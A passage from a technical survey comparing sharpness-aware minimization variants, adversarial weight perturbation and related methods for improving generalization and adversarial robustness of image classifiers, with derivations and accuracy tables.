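If rescaling multiplies each weight by its own factor in a, it divides each entry of g by the matching factor and each entry of F by the factors for its row and column. Each entry of the step v is then multiplied by its factor in a, as invariance requires. However, a network that allows rescaling always has a direction in weight space that leaves every prediction unchanged, so F has no inverse.

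F is also far too large to store. Kim, Li and colleagues keep only its diagonal and estimate each entry as fᵢ = gᵢ², the square of the batch gradient. Using this estimate directly gives the step vᵢ = ρ/(gᵢ√k) for k weights, which is invariant to rescaling but moves a weight furthest when the loss is least sensitive to it. In their experiments, they replace 1/fᵢ with 1/(1 + κfᵢ), usually with κ = 1.

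With that replacement, Fisher SAM is close to ordinary SAM whenever the individual gradient coordinates are small, so the practical version loses most of the invariance that motivated the method. In the two-weight example with c = 0.01, the first-order rise in loss is 7.04 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), compared with 7.07 times for SAM. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 36 million weights, each fᵢ is about 0.00000003, and the two perturbations are practically identical.

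### How the methods compare in accuracy

Both papers trained many of the same networks on CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy for four of them.

| Network | SAM, Kwon and colleagues | Adaptive SAM, Kwon and colleagues | SAM, Kim, Li and colleagues | Adaptive SAM, Kim, Li and colleagues | Fisher SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 75.16% | 75.86% | 76.44% | 76.32% | 76.86% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 81.48% | 82.30% | 82.63% | 82.41% | 82.92% |
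| WideResNet-28-10 | 83.42% | 83.68% | 85.60% | 85.20% | 85.60% |
| PyramidNet-272 | 89.36% | 89.90% | 85.19% | 85.05% | 86.93% |

Adaptive SAM beats SAM on all eight networks tested in the first paper but loses to it on five of the eight in the second. Each paper tunes its own method but takes SAM's radius from earlier work, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The gains are small in the larger tests. On ImageNet, Kwon and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to 76.63% accuracy with adaptive SAM and 76.39% with SAM. On German-to-English translation, adaptive SAM scored 35.02 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, compared with 34.78 for SAM and 34.86 for ordinary training. Kim, Li and colleagues trained a pretrained vision transformer for three more epochs on ImageNet and reached 82.17% accuracy with Fisher SAM and 81.99% with SAM.

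Fisher SAM's advantage may owe more to its radius than to the shape of its set. On CIFAR-10 it used a radius of 0.1, twice SAM's 0.05. For the PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, where it gained most, it used 0.5 against SAM's 0.05. When the training labels were noisy, both methods used a radius of 0.1 and κ was only 0.001, so they were nearly the same method, and their accuracies stayed within about 0.4 points of each other. The difference in radius may also explain a test in which Kim, Li and colleagues moved the trained weights along the gradient. Accuracy fell least for Fisher SAM, which had again trained with twice SAM's radius.

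### When the set moves with the weights

Danskin's theorem covers a maximum over a fixed set, and both new sets change with w. For adaptive SAM, the substitution v = |w|u solves this. The objective becomes

max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + |w|u),

where the set no longer depends on w. If the best u is unique and no weight is zero, the theorem applies, and coordinate i of the gradient is

(1 + sign(wᵢ)uᵢ) · gᵢ(w + |w|u).

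The factor in front appears because raising a positive weight also raises the amount by which the perturbation can change it.

Kwon and colleagues leave this factor out. Their published algorithm computes the gradient at w + v and applies it directly to w, as SAM does. The Towhee library also omits the factor. It scales the ascent step by w², restores the old weights, and then takes an ordinary optimizer step.

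For the loss ½(w₁w₂)² at (1, 1) with ρ = 0.1, the worst relative change raises each weight by 7.07%, so both coordinates of the true gradient are 1.0707⁴, or 1.314. Because of the omission, the published rule gives 1.0707³, or 1.227, which is about 7% too small.

To first order, the missing part of coordinate i is

ρwᵢgᵢ² / ‖|w|g‖.

The term that adaptive SAM drops has the same sign as the weight, so including it would shrink the weights, especially those with large gradients. It is of order ρ, whereas the term that SAM drops is of order ρ², so adaptive SAM's update differs from the gradient of its objective even at first order. In a large network the effect is probably small. With ρ = 0.5 spread evenly over 36 million weights, each factor differs from 1 by about 0.008%. The error matters only if a few weights account for much of the perturbation.

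Fisher SAM's substitution, v = F^(−1/2)u, would require differentiating F with respect to the weights, but Kim, Li and colleagues also use only the gradient at w + v. Adversarial weight perturbation uses a set that depends on the weights as well, with a radius for each layer proportional to the norm of that layer's weights.

### More general families

Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*, start from the Hessian rather than the perturbation set. They define sharpness as

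φ( average over v of ψ(½vᵀHv) ),

where φ, ψ and the distribution of v are free choices. With several such averages, they prove, the formula can represent any continuous function of the Hessian. For example, if v is a random Gaussian vector, the average of ½vᵀHv gives the sum of the eigenvalues, and its variance gives the sum of their squares. Each choice comes with a training objective that provably favours minima where that measure is low. They note that Fisher SAM has no comparable guarantee.

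One of their proposals, Det-SAM, minimizes the determinant of H, the product of its eigenvalues, because rescaling doesn't change it in an example with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². But the determinant is zero at every minimum in that example, so it can't be used to distinguish between minima. In a footnote, they specify the product of the nonzero eigenvalues, but rescaling changes that product from 4 at (1, 1) to about 200 at (10, 0.1).

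Another family of methods generalizes Fisher SAM by allowing Riemannian metrics other than F. A Riemannian metric is a rule for measuring the size of small changes, and the rule can vary from point to point. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes Riemannian SAM, a 2023 method by Yun and Yang that accepts any such metric. *Monge SAM* (2025) takes its metric from the loss surface, so unlike Fisher SAM it isn't restricted to networks that output probabilities.

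Like rescaling, some rotations of a network's weights leave its function unchanged. In a transformer, attention depends on the weight matrices W_Q and W_K only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Rotating both matrices in the same way preserves the product but changes their individual entries, so adaptive sharpness can change. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers therefore need sharpness measures defined on whole classes of equivalent weights.

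### Does invariant sharpness predict generalization?

Kwon and colleagues trained a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with 625 combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and kept the networks with over 99% training accuracy. They compared sharpness with the gap between training and test performance using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that two quantities put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness, so about 59% and 82% of pairs were in the same order as the gap. These figures are optimistic because Kwon and colleagues chose the radius that gave the highest correlation for each measure.

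In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger and more varied models, focusing on test error rather than the gap. To find the worst weight perturbation, they adapted the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses on inputs and found that 20 steps were usually enough.

They also had to account for a scaling that adaptive sharpness does not remove. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness without changing its predictions. They therefore measured sharpness both with and without dividing the scores by their standard deviation.

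Adaptive sharpness was a poor predictor in every large-scale setting:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, its correlation with test error was near zero or negative.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, it did not identify the best ImageNet classifiers. On sketches and other unusual images, flatter models did consistently worse.
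- Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, the correlation was never above 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

To check whether scale or architecture was the cause, they trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks did generalize better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on how they treated the scores. For the transformers, it fell as low as −0.68.

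Their explanation is that sharpness mostly tracks the learning rate. Larger learning rates lead to flatter networks and often help when training starts from random weights. In fine-tuning, a large learning rate can destroy useful features the model already has, so the flatter model does worse on unfamiliar data.

A diagonal linear network shows why a better invariant measure may not fix this. Each coefficient βᵢ of the network is a product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the |βᵢ|, while the worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. Both are invariant, but the sum predicts generalization well when only a few true coefficients are nonzero, and the maximum does when many are. The choice of measure therefore depends on the data. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another scale-invariant measure, likewise treats invariance as necessary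 but not sufficient.

Recent results mostly repeat the pattern in which sharpness tracks generalization within a group of networks but not between groups. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.69 between adaptive sharpness and the generalization gap within each optimizer, at a fixed learning rate. But Muon's networks had less than half the sharpness of those trained with Adam or ordinary stochastic gradient descent (0.82 against 1.93 and 2.06), even though the gaps were similar. The expected correlation also did not appear when the learning rate changed during training. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) reports that plain Hessian measures likewise tracked the gap when only the batch size varied, but not across optimizers.

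Other measures do better in particular settings. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) compares measures on 1,152 models with different architectures and optimizers, and finds that its own measure correlates with the gap significantly better than adaptive sharpness does. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) reports a strong positive correlation for a scale-invariant measure of the last layers of convolutional networks. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that sharpness explains much more when paired with a measure of network complexity, although the result depends heavily on the perturbation size.

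None of this rules out a benefit from SAM. A method can improve accuracy and reduce sharpness without the reduced sharpness causing the improved accuracy, and sharpness can be a poor way to rank networks that differ in many other ways.

### Choosing a norm for inputs and for weights

The units problem exists for inputs too. Dinh and colleagues point out that preprocessing the data can change the network's gradient with respect to its input without changing what the whole system does. Multiplying every pixel value by four, for instance, makes that gradient four times smaller. Adversarial training can correct for this easily because the threat model fixes which images the attacker can produce. Multiplying the budget by four as well keeps the set of permitted images the same.

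Choosing a norm for inputs therefore means making an assumption about what an attacker can do, and that assumption can be wrong. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change it by a large Euclidean distance, even though a person would hardly notice. A network's robust accuracy within a small Euclidean distance does not show that it can withstand an attacker who shifts images.

SAM has no attacker whose abilities would determine the perturbation set. Requiring equivalent networks to have equal sharpness excludes the plain ball but allows adaptive SAM's set, the exact Fisher set and many others. Researchers choose among these by accuracy on held-out data, as they do for ρ, and their choice may not work as well for another dataset or architecture.

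## Perturbing inputs and weights together: adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains a network against altered inputs and altered weights at the same time. Wu, Xia and Wang proposed it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, some months before SAM appeared. Training on the altered inputs makes the network robust on its training images, and altering the weights helps that robustness carry over to new images. Because AWP always trains on adversarial inputs, its results can't show whether flatness alone would make a network robust.

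### The gap between training and test robustness

Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a small, widely used image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The trained network correctly classified 84% of the training images under PGD attack, but only 43% of the test images. In ordinary training on unaltered images, the gap between training and test accuracy is less than 10 points.

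Most of the gap between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images opened late in training. The learning rate dropped tenfold at epoch 100, and robust accuracy on the test images peaked at epoch 103. It then fell, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Early stopping avoids this robust overfitting by using the network saved at the peak, but it also gives up the rest of training, even though robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60% at that point.

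To see how the overfitting related to sharpness, Wu and colleagues moved the weights along a random direction, scaled to the size of each filter, and plotted the adversarial loss. Two earlier studies had tried this and found no clear connection, but they computed the adversarial examples once, for the original weights, and reused them at every point along the line. Examples made for one set of weights are weaker against another, so these studies underestimated the loss away from the original weights. Wu and colleagues used PGD to generate new examples at each point. The loss curve stayed flat until about the best epoch, then became sharper as the gap widened.

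They found the same pattern with two other architectures, two other datasets, attacks under the 2-norm and two other learning-rate schedules. A falling learning rate could explain part of the pattern, since lower learning rates tend to produce sharper networks. But on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the overfitting and sharpening both began around epoch 10, long before the first cut in the learning rate.

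### The combined objective

Let L_adv(w) be the loss that adversarial training minimizes, with the worst δ for each example already included. AWP adds a sharpness term, L_adv(w + v) − L_adv(w), to this loss. The two copies of L_adv(w) cancel, which leaves

min over w of [ max over v in V of L_adv(w + v) ],

where V is the set of permitted weight perturbations. If ε is zero and V is a ball of radius ρ, this is SAM's objective. If V contains only zero, it is ordinary adversarial training.

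Wu and colleagues limit the perturbation separately in each layer l:

‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖,

where γ is usually 0.005 or 0.01. They give two reasons for a relative limit: typical weights differ in size from layer to layer, and rescaling one layer against the next can leave a ReLU network's function unchanged. The limit scales with each layer's weights, so rescaling whole layers has no effect on the worst-case loss.

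Rescaling a single hidden unit can still change how far the other weights in its layer may move. Suppose a layer has two weights, both equal to 1, each leading to a different hidden unit. The limit on the layer's perturbation, γ times the norm of its weights, is then 1.41γ. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing that unit's outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the limit to 10.05γ. The second weight can now move about seven times as far, although its role is the same. Adaptive SAM avoids this by measuring each weight's change relative to that weight's own size.

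As with adaptive SAM, the set of permitted perturbations depends on w, and the update leaves out the term this dependence adds to the gradient. The resulting error is small because, in each layer, the omitted term is at most γ times as long as the layer's gradient at w + v, or 0.5% of that gradient's length when γ = 0.005.

### Whether the maximizations can change places

Wu and colleagues remark that "these two maximizations are not exchangeable", because v has to maximize the loss over all the examples together and not the loss on each one. The reason is sound, but the remark is misleading. For a given w, the two searches form a single maximum over v and all the input perturbations:

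max over v, δ₁, …, δₙ of (1/n) Σ L(w + v; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

The value of such a maximum does not depend on which variable is maximized first. Moving the maximum over v inside the sum would change the problem, because each example would then have its own weight perturbation.

For example, add input perturbations to the earlier pair of examples, so that their losses are (w + δ − 1)² and (w + δ + 1)², again with w = 0. Let the weight perturbation v be at most 0.5 in size and each input perturbation δ at most 0.1. With a shared v, the highest average loss is 1.46, whether v or the two δs are chosen first. With a separate v for each example, the highest average is 2.56, because both losses can reach that value.

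The order of the two searches can matter in practice because neither finds the exact maximum. AWP attacks the inputs first, using the unperturbed weights, so its adversarial examples are slightly more effective against w than against w + v. Alternating between the two searches would reduce this mismatch.

### One training step

With the default settings, each update runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch and run ten steps of PGD on every image, using the current weights w.
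2. Compute the weight gradient of the average loss on the altered images. Let g_l be its part in layer l.
3. Move each layer uphill to its limit, v_l = γ‖w_l‖g_l / ‖g_l‖.
4. Compute the gradient on the same altered images at w + v.
5. Go back to w and subtract η times this second gradient.

Apart from the layerwise limit, steps 2 to 5 are SAM's update on a batch of adversarial examples. To first order, the perturbation raises the loss by γ Σ ‖w_l‖‖g_l‖, while SAM's perturbation raises it by ρ‖g‖.

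SAM takes about twice as long as ordinary training, but AWP adds only about 8% to the time adversarial training takes. This is because adversarial training with ten PGD steps already computes 11 gradients per update, and AWP adds one more.

### Results

The table compares adversarial training with and without AWP on the PreAct ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is measured against 20 steps of PGD, and each entry lists the result without AWP first. The input perturbation budget is 8/255 under the ∞-norm and 128/255 under the 2-norm.

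| Data and norm | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, final epoch | Clean accuracy, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ∞-norm | 52.8% / 55.4% | 44.4% / 54.7% | 85.6% / 82.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm | 69.2% / 72.7% | 65.9% / 72.1% | 89.6% / 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ∞-norm | 27.2% / 30.7% | 20.8% / 30.3% | 56.3% / 54.2% |
| SVHN, ∞-norm | 53.4% / 59.1% | 44.5% / 55.9% | 92.2% / 93.9% |

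On CIFAR-10 under the ∞-norm, AWP improves the final network's robust accuracy by 10.3 points. Early stopping alone would recover 8.4 of those points, so AWP's 2.6-point lead at the best epoch is a fairer measure of its benefit. That lead comes with a 3.6-point loss in clean accuracy. The best-epoch figures are slightly optimistic for both methods because Wu and colleagues chose the epoch by robust accuracy on the test images.

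Other common remedies for overfitting helped less. Wu and colleagues tried penalties on the 1-norm and 2-norm of the weights, cutout (which blanks out part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). All four made the final network more robust than plain adversarial training did, but none beat early stopping by more than 0.1 points.

They also added AWP to five training methods on larger WideResNets and tested the results with AutoAttack.

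| Training method | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% | 86.07% | 85.57% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 84.65% | 85.36% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | 84.17% | 84.43% |
| Pretraining on other data | 54.92% | 57.39% | 87.89% | 88.33% |
| RST | 59.53% | 60.05% | 89.69% | 88.25% |

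The TRADES loss is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image plus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions for the unaltered and altered images. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. MART gives extra weight to examples the network misclassifies. RST trains on 500,000 additional unlabelled images, using labels predicted by an ordinary network.

At the time, AWP ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard both with and without additional data. The gains under AutoAttack make it unlikely that AWP merely obscures the gradients that PGD relies on. The gains are smallest for RST, at half a point, and AWP also lowered RST's clean accuracy by 1.4 points. RST already uses ten times as many extra images as the CIFAR-10 training set contains, which presumably leaves less overfitting for AWP to prevent.

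### How many steps, how far and in which direction

Taking five or ten ascent steps on the weights instead of one made almost no difference to robust accuracy. Alternating two or three times between the input and weight searches helped only slightly and took much more time. AWP therefore takes ten steps on the inputs and one on the weights. A single step on the weights is enough, as in SAM, perhaps because the tests of robust accuracy alter only the inputs.

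The size of the weight perturbation, γ, matters more than the norm used to limit it. Both standard adversarial training and TRADES improved noticeably with γ between 0.001 and 0.005, while choosing the 1-norm or the 2-norm made little difference.

Random perturbations were far less effective. Up to γ = 0.3, they left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and they began to flatten the loss only at γ of about 0.6. At γ = 1, where the noise is as large as the weights, the loss was about as flat as with AWP at γ = 0.005. By then the noise had made the network hard to train, and robust accuracy had fallen on both training and test images.

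### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu and colleagues support AWP with the same kind of bound that Foret and colleagues used for SAM. In this argument, L_adv(w) is the share of training examples that the worst input perturbation makes the network misclassify, so it lies between 0 and 1. Let u be Gaussian noise on the weights with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. With probability at least 1 − p over the choice of n training examples, the noisy network's expected robust error on new data is at most

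L_adv(w) + [ average over u of L_adv(w + u) − L_adv(w) ] + 4√((K + ln(2n/p)) / n).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and a distribution centred on zero. If both distributions have standard deviation σ = α‖w‖, K equals 1/(2α²) for every w. The last term is then constant, and training can reduce only the robust error on the training set and the average sharpness in the brackets. AWP replaces that average with a maximum.

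This replacement is the weak step, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion pointed out for SAM's bound. The inequality still holds, except for rare noise that falls outside the permitted set, but the maximum can be a very poor estimate of the average. If the loss curves along one direction out of a million, the worst perturbation of a given length raises the loss a million times as much as a random one does on average. Training with random noise directly reduces the quantity in the bound, so if the bound explained AWP's success, random noise of the same size should work at least as well, but in the experiments it had almost no effect.

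Like SAM's bound, this one is also far too loose to say anything about a real network. For noise of typical length γ‖w‖ spread over k weights, α is γ/√k and K is k/(2γ²). With 10 million weights, γ = 0.005 and 50,000 training images, the last term is about 8,000, while the error it limits cannot exceed 1. (Wu and colleagues write K as 1/(2α), which would still give about 10.)

### When more flatness lowers robustness

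Wu and colleagues warn that the flattest network isn't necessarily the most robust. Among the existing methods they compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss curve and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the best test robustness. Among their AWP runs, γ = 0.02 gave the flattest curve and the smallest gap, but robust accuracy was lower on both training and test images. A large enough weight perturbation reduces both training robustness and the gap, and test robustness falls when training robustness drops by more than the gap does.

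Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, varied the size of AWP's perturbation from one-eighth to eight times its usual value. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it sharply. They conclude that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. In their view, tolerance to weight changes does not by itself produce tolerance to input changes, and the two compete for the network's capacity.

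They then tested which examples the weight perturbation should target. Computing v only from adversarial examples with a low loss was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while computing it only from those with a high loss did not stop the overfitting and made the network less robust. This suggests that the perturbation works by keeping the network from memorizing examples that already have a low loss.

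### Robust weight perturbation and other variants

Yu and colleagues turned this finding into a method, robust weight perturbation. At each ascent step, it computes the weight gradient only from adversarial examples whose loss is below a threshold, and it stops once none are left or after ten steps. The threshold on CIFAR-10 is 1.7, the loss when the network gives the correct class a probability of 18%. Guessing evenly among the ten classes would give a loss of 2.3, so the method leaves out only examples on which the network does little better than guessing, or worse.

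The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The C&W attack runs PGD on a loss that compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes.

| Network, training method and attack | Without weight perturbation | AWP | Robust weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18, standard, PGD | 52.32% | 55.54% | 58.55% |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard, PGD | 55.47% | 58.57% | 62.87% |
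| WideResNet-34-10, standard, C&W | 54.51% | 55.78% | 56.62% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES, PGD | 56.05% | 59.20% | 60.45% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES, C&W | 53.67% | 55.92% | 58.07% |

With standard adversarial training on the WideResNet, the lead over AWP shrinks from 4.3 points against PGD to 0.8 against C&W. Much of the 4.3-point lead probably reflects PGD's difficulty with the cross-entropy loss. With TRADES, the lead is 2.2 points against C&W, which is better evidence of a real improvement. Clean accuracy is also higher than with AWP in both cases, by 1.2 and 1.6 points.

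Unlike AWP, this method benefits from more ascent steps, up to about seven. A likely reason is that once a step has pushed some examples' losses above the threshold, the next step can focus on the examples still below it.

The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) describes another variant, which adapts the perturbation from layer to layer to discourage networks from learning shortcuts that only look robust. More often, researchers have used AWP unchanged as one part of a larger method. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) builds on TRADES with AWP, computing both terms of the TRADES loss at the perturbed weights. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports 56.78% accuracy under AutoAttack for its method combined with AWP, only 0.6 points above TRADES with AWP. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) still described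 AWP as the leading earlier defence among methods without additional or synthetic data on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack.

### Weight averaging and generated data

The most robust networks now rely on two other techniques. One is weight averaging, which keeps a running average w̄ of the weights during training and uses it for testing:

w̄ ← τw̄ + (1 − τ)w.

With the common choice τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 steps. Computing it requires no extra gradients. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that averaging raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and kept it high for about 25 epochs.

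Weight averaging may work partly in the same way as AWP. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) cites an argument that averaging flattens the adversarial loss and so narrows the gap between training and test robustness. But the paper shows that the averaged network also starts to overfit after the learning rate falls. The two techniques can be combined. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) groups both as ways of smoothing in weight space and tests its own method with each.

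Generated data has had a much larger effect. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and on images generated by a diffusion model that had learned only from CIFAR-10. They used TRADES and weight averaging, and kept the number of training steps fixed as they added images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

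| Generated images | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network lost nine points after its best epoch despite the weight averaging. With 500,000 or more, robust overfitting disappeared, and the best epoch improved by more than AWP had ever improved it. Longer training now helped instead of hurting. A larger network trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images reached 70.69%, which is 14.5 points above TRADES with AWP, partly because the network was larger and trained for longer. A network closer in size, trained for 400 epochs with 1 million generated images, was still seven points ahead.

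Later work has kept this recipe. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% under AutoAttack with 300 million generated images. The training settings they list include TRADES, weight averaging and label smoothing (which makes the target labels slightly less certain), but not weight perturbation. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use TRADES, weight averaging and generated images without perturbing the weights. They report that a 2025 vision transformer trained with the recipe reached 71.3%. They raised this to 72.0% by also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features.

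*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard at a budget of 8, none of them published after 2024. The most robust model had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy.

AWP remains a standard point of comparison. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGAT*, list it among the main methods for training a single model, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) cites it as a remedy for robust overfitting. It also remains competitive when training uses no generated images. In that setting, Huang and colleagues reached 57.7% with a WideResNet-34-10, only 1.5 points more than TRADES with AWP had reached on the same architecture six years earlier.

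Adding AWP to the current recipe would probably help little. The closest evidence is its half-point gain on top of RST's 500,000 extra images. Huang and colleagues similarly note that newer remedies for robust overfitting tend to raise robustness but lower clean accuracy once training includes generated images. With 20 million generated images, one of these remedies, IKL, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 67.31% to 67.75% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.44% to 92.16%.

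## SAM alone, tested against adversarial inputs

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with SAM on unaltered images, then tested them on adversarial inputs. The networks withstood weak attacks noticeably better than ordinarily trained networks, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. They attribute the result to a duality between weight and input perturbations and propose SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when accuracy matters more than robustness. The gain in robustness looks real, but it is much smaller than the gain from adversarial training, and the duality only partly explains it.

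### The argument from one layer

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by δ gives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, and changing the weights by v gives (W + v)x = Wx + vx. In both cases the later layers receive Wx plus a small error. Zhang and colleagues reason that a network trained to tolerate the error vx should also tolerate Wδ.

For a fully connected layer, part of this argument is exact. Given any δ, the weight change

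v = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

satisfies vx = Wδ, so it affects this input exactly as δ does. *The activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks* (2022) describes the same relation, including the smallest weight change that achieves the match. The length of v is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖, which is at most ε‖W‖/‖x‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If the loss on x stays low under every change to W of length up to ρ, it therefore also stays low under every input change of length up to

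ε = ρ‖x‖ / ‖W‖.

The same factor appears in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021), which shows that the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times as long as the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights. Ma and Ying also trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one with various learning rates and batch sizes. The two gradients were strongly correlated across the resulting networks.

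The guarantee depends on ‖W‖, which SAM does not necessarily keep small. Take a linear classifier with score w·x and the input x = (1, 0). The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) both give a score of 1. A weight change of length 0.1 can lower the score only to 0.9 with either set of weights, because the second weight is multiplied by zero. An input change of length 0.1 can lower the score to 0.9 with the first set but to −0.005 with the second, which reverses the decision. An attacker can exploit a large weight on a feature that is absent from the training data, but changing that weight does not affect the training loss that SAM uses.

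The matching v also depends on x, whereas SAM normally uses one v for a whole group of examples. In a group of 128, raising the loss on one image by 2.3 raises the average by only 0.018, so the average loss can be flat while individual images remain vulnerable. In a convolutional layer, the same filter weights act at every position in the image, so changing them cannot reproduce every possible change to the pixels.

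Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, call the duality "weak" because the existing proof covers only linear models with Gaussian data. They extend it to deep networks through the matrices of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs and the weights. To first order, a weight change can match any input change of length ε if its own length may be up to

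(σ_x / σ_w) ε,

where σ_x is the largest singular value of the input matrix and σ_w the smallest singular value of the weight matrix. For CIFAR-100 they measured 13.48 and 4.55, a ratio of about 3. A 2-norm budget of 32/255 then corresponds to a weight radius of about 0.37, and the usual budget of 128/255 to about 1.5. Zhang and colleagues used radii up to 0.5, enough for the smaller budget but not for the usual one. The comparison is rough, since the networks differ and each image again needs its own weight change.

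### Linear classifiers and the size of the weights

In the earlier linear classifier, the penalty on the margin y(w·x) was ε‖w‖ for input changes and ρ‖x‖ for weight changes. Multiplying w by ten lets the classifier tolerate weight changes ten times as large but doesn't move the decision boundary, so an attacker needs the same input change as before.

The two penalties coincide if the weight radius is proportional to ‖w‖. With

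ρ = ε‖w‖ / ‖x‖,

the weight change also lowers the margin by ε‖w‖. If all inputs have the same length, a single proportion works for every example. A CIFAR image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of about 30, so an input budget of 32/255 corresponds to a weight radius of about 0.4% of ‖w‖. AWP's layerwise limits are relative in the same way, whereas standard SAM keeps ρ fixed.

With a hidden layer, SAM can favour smaller weights even at a fixed radius. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, analyse SAM with a separate perturbation for each example. In a linear classifier, they find, SAM only changes how much each example counts. It multiplies the example's gradient by

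(1 + eᵐ) / (1 + e^(m − ρ‖x‖)),

where m is the margin. If ρ‖x‖ = 1, the factor is 2.5 for an example with margin 3 and only 1.03 for one with margin −3. SAM therefore puts relatively more effort into examples the classifier already gets right.

In a two-layer linear network with score a·(Wx), a weight change of length ρ lowers the margin by about

ρ√(‖Wx‖² + ‖x‖²‖a‖²).

This penalty shrinks when the hidden activations Wx or the last-layer weights a shrink. Baek and colleagues prove that part of SAM's update acts approximately like a penalty on both, and they found that both shrank in a ResNet-18 trained with SAM. This may be one way SAM improves robustness, but smaller weights alone are not enough. Halving the last-layer weights halves both the score and its sensitivity to the input, so the same attacks still succeed.

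### A model with robust and fragile features

Zhang and colleagues support their argument with a model in which each input has one robust feature and n fragile ones. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust feature equals y with probability p > 1/2 and −y otherwise, and a small perturbation cannot change its sign. Each fragile feature is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Many fragile features together can predict the label well, but an attacker who shifts each one by more than η can make them predict the wrong label on average.

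The classifier is linear. Its reliance on the robust feature is

R = w₁ / (w₂ + … + wₙ₊₁),

and ordinary training gives

R₀ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2nη).

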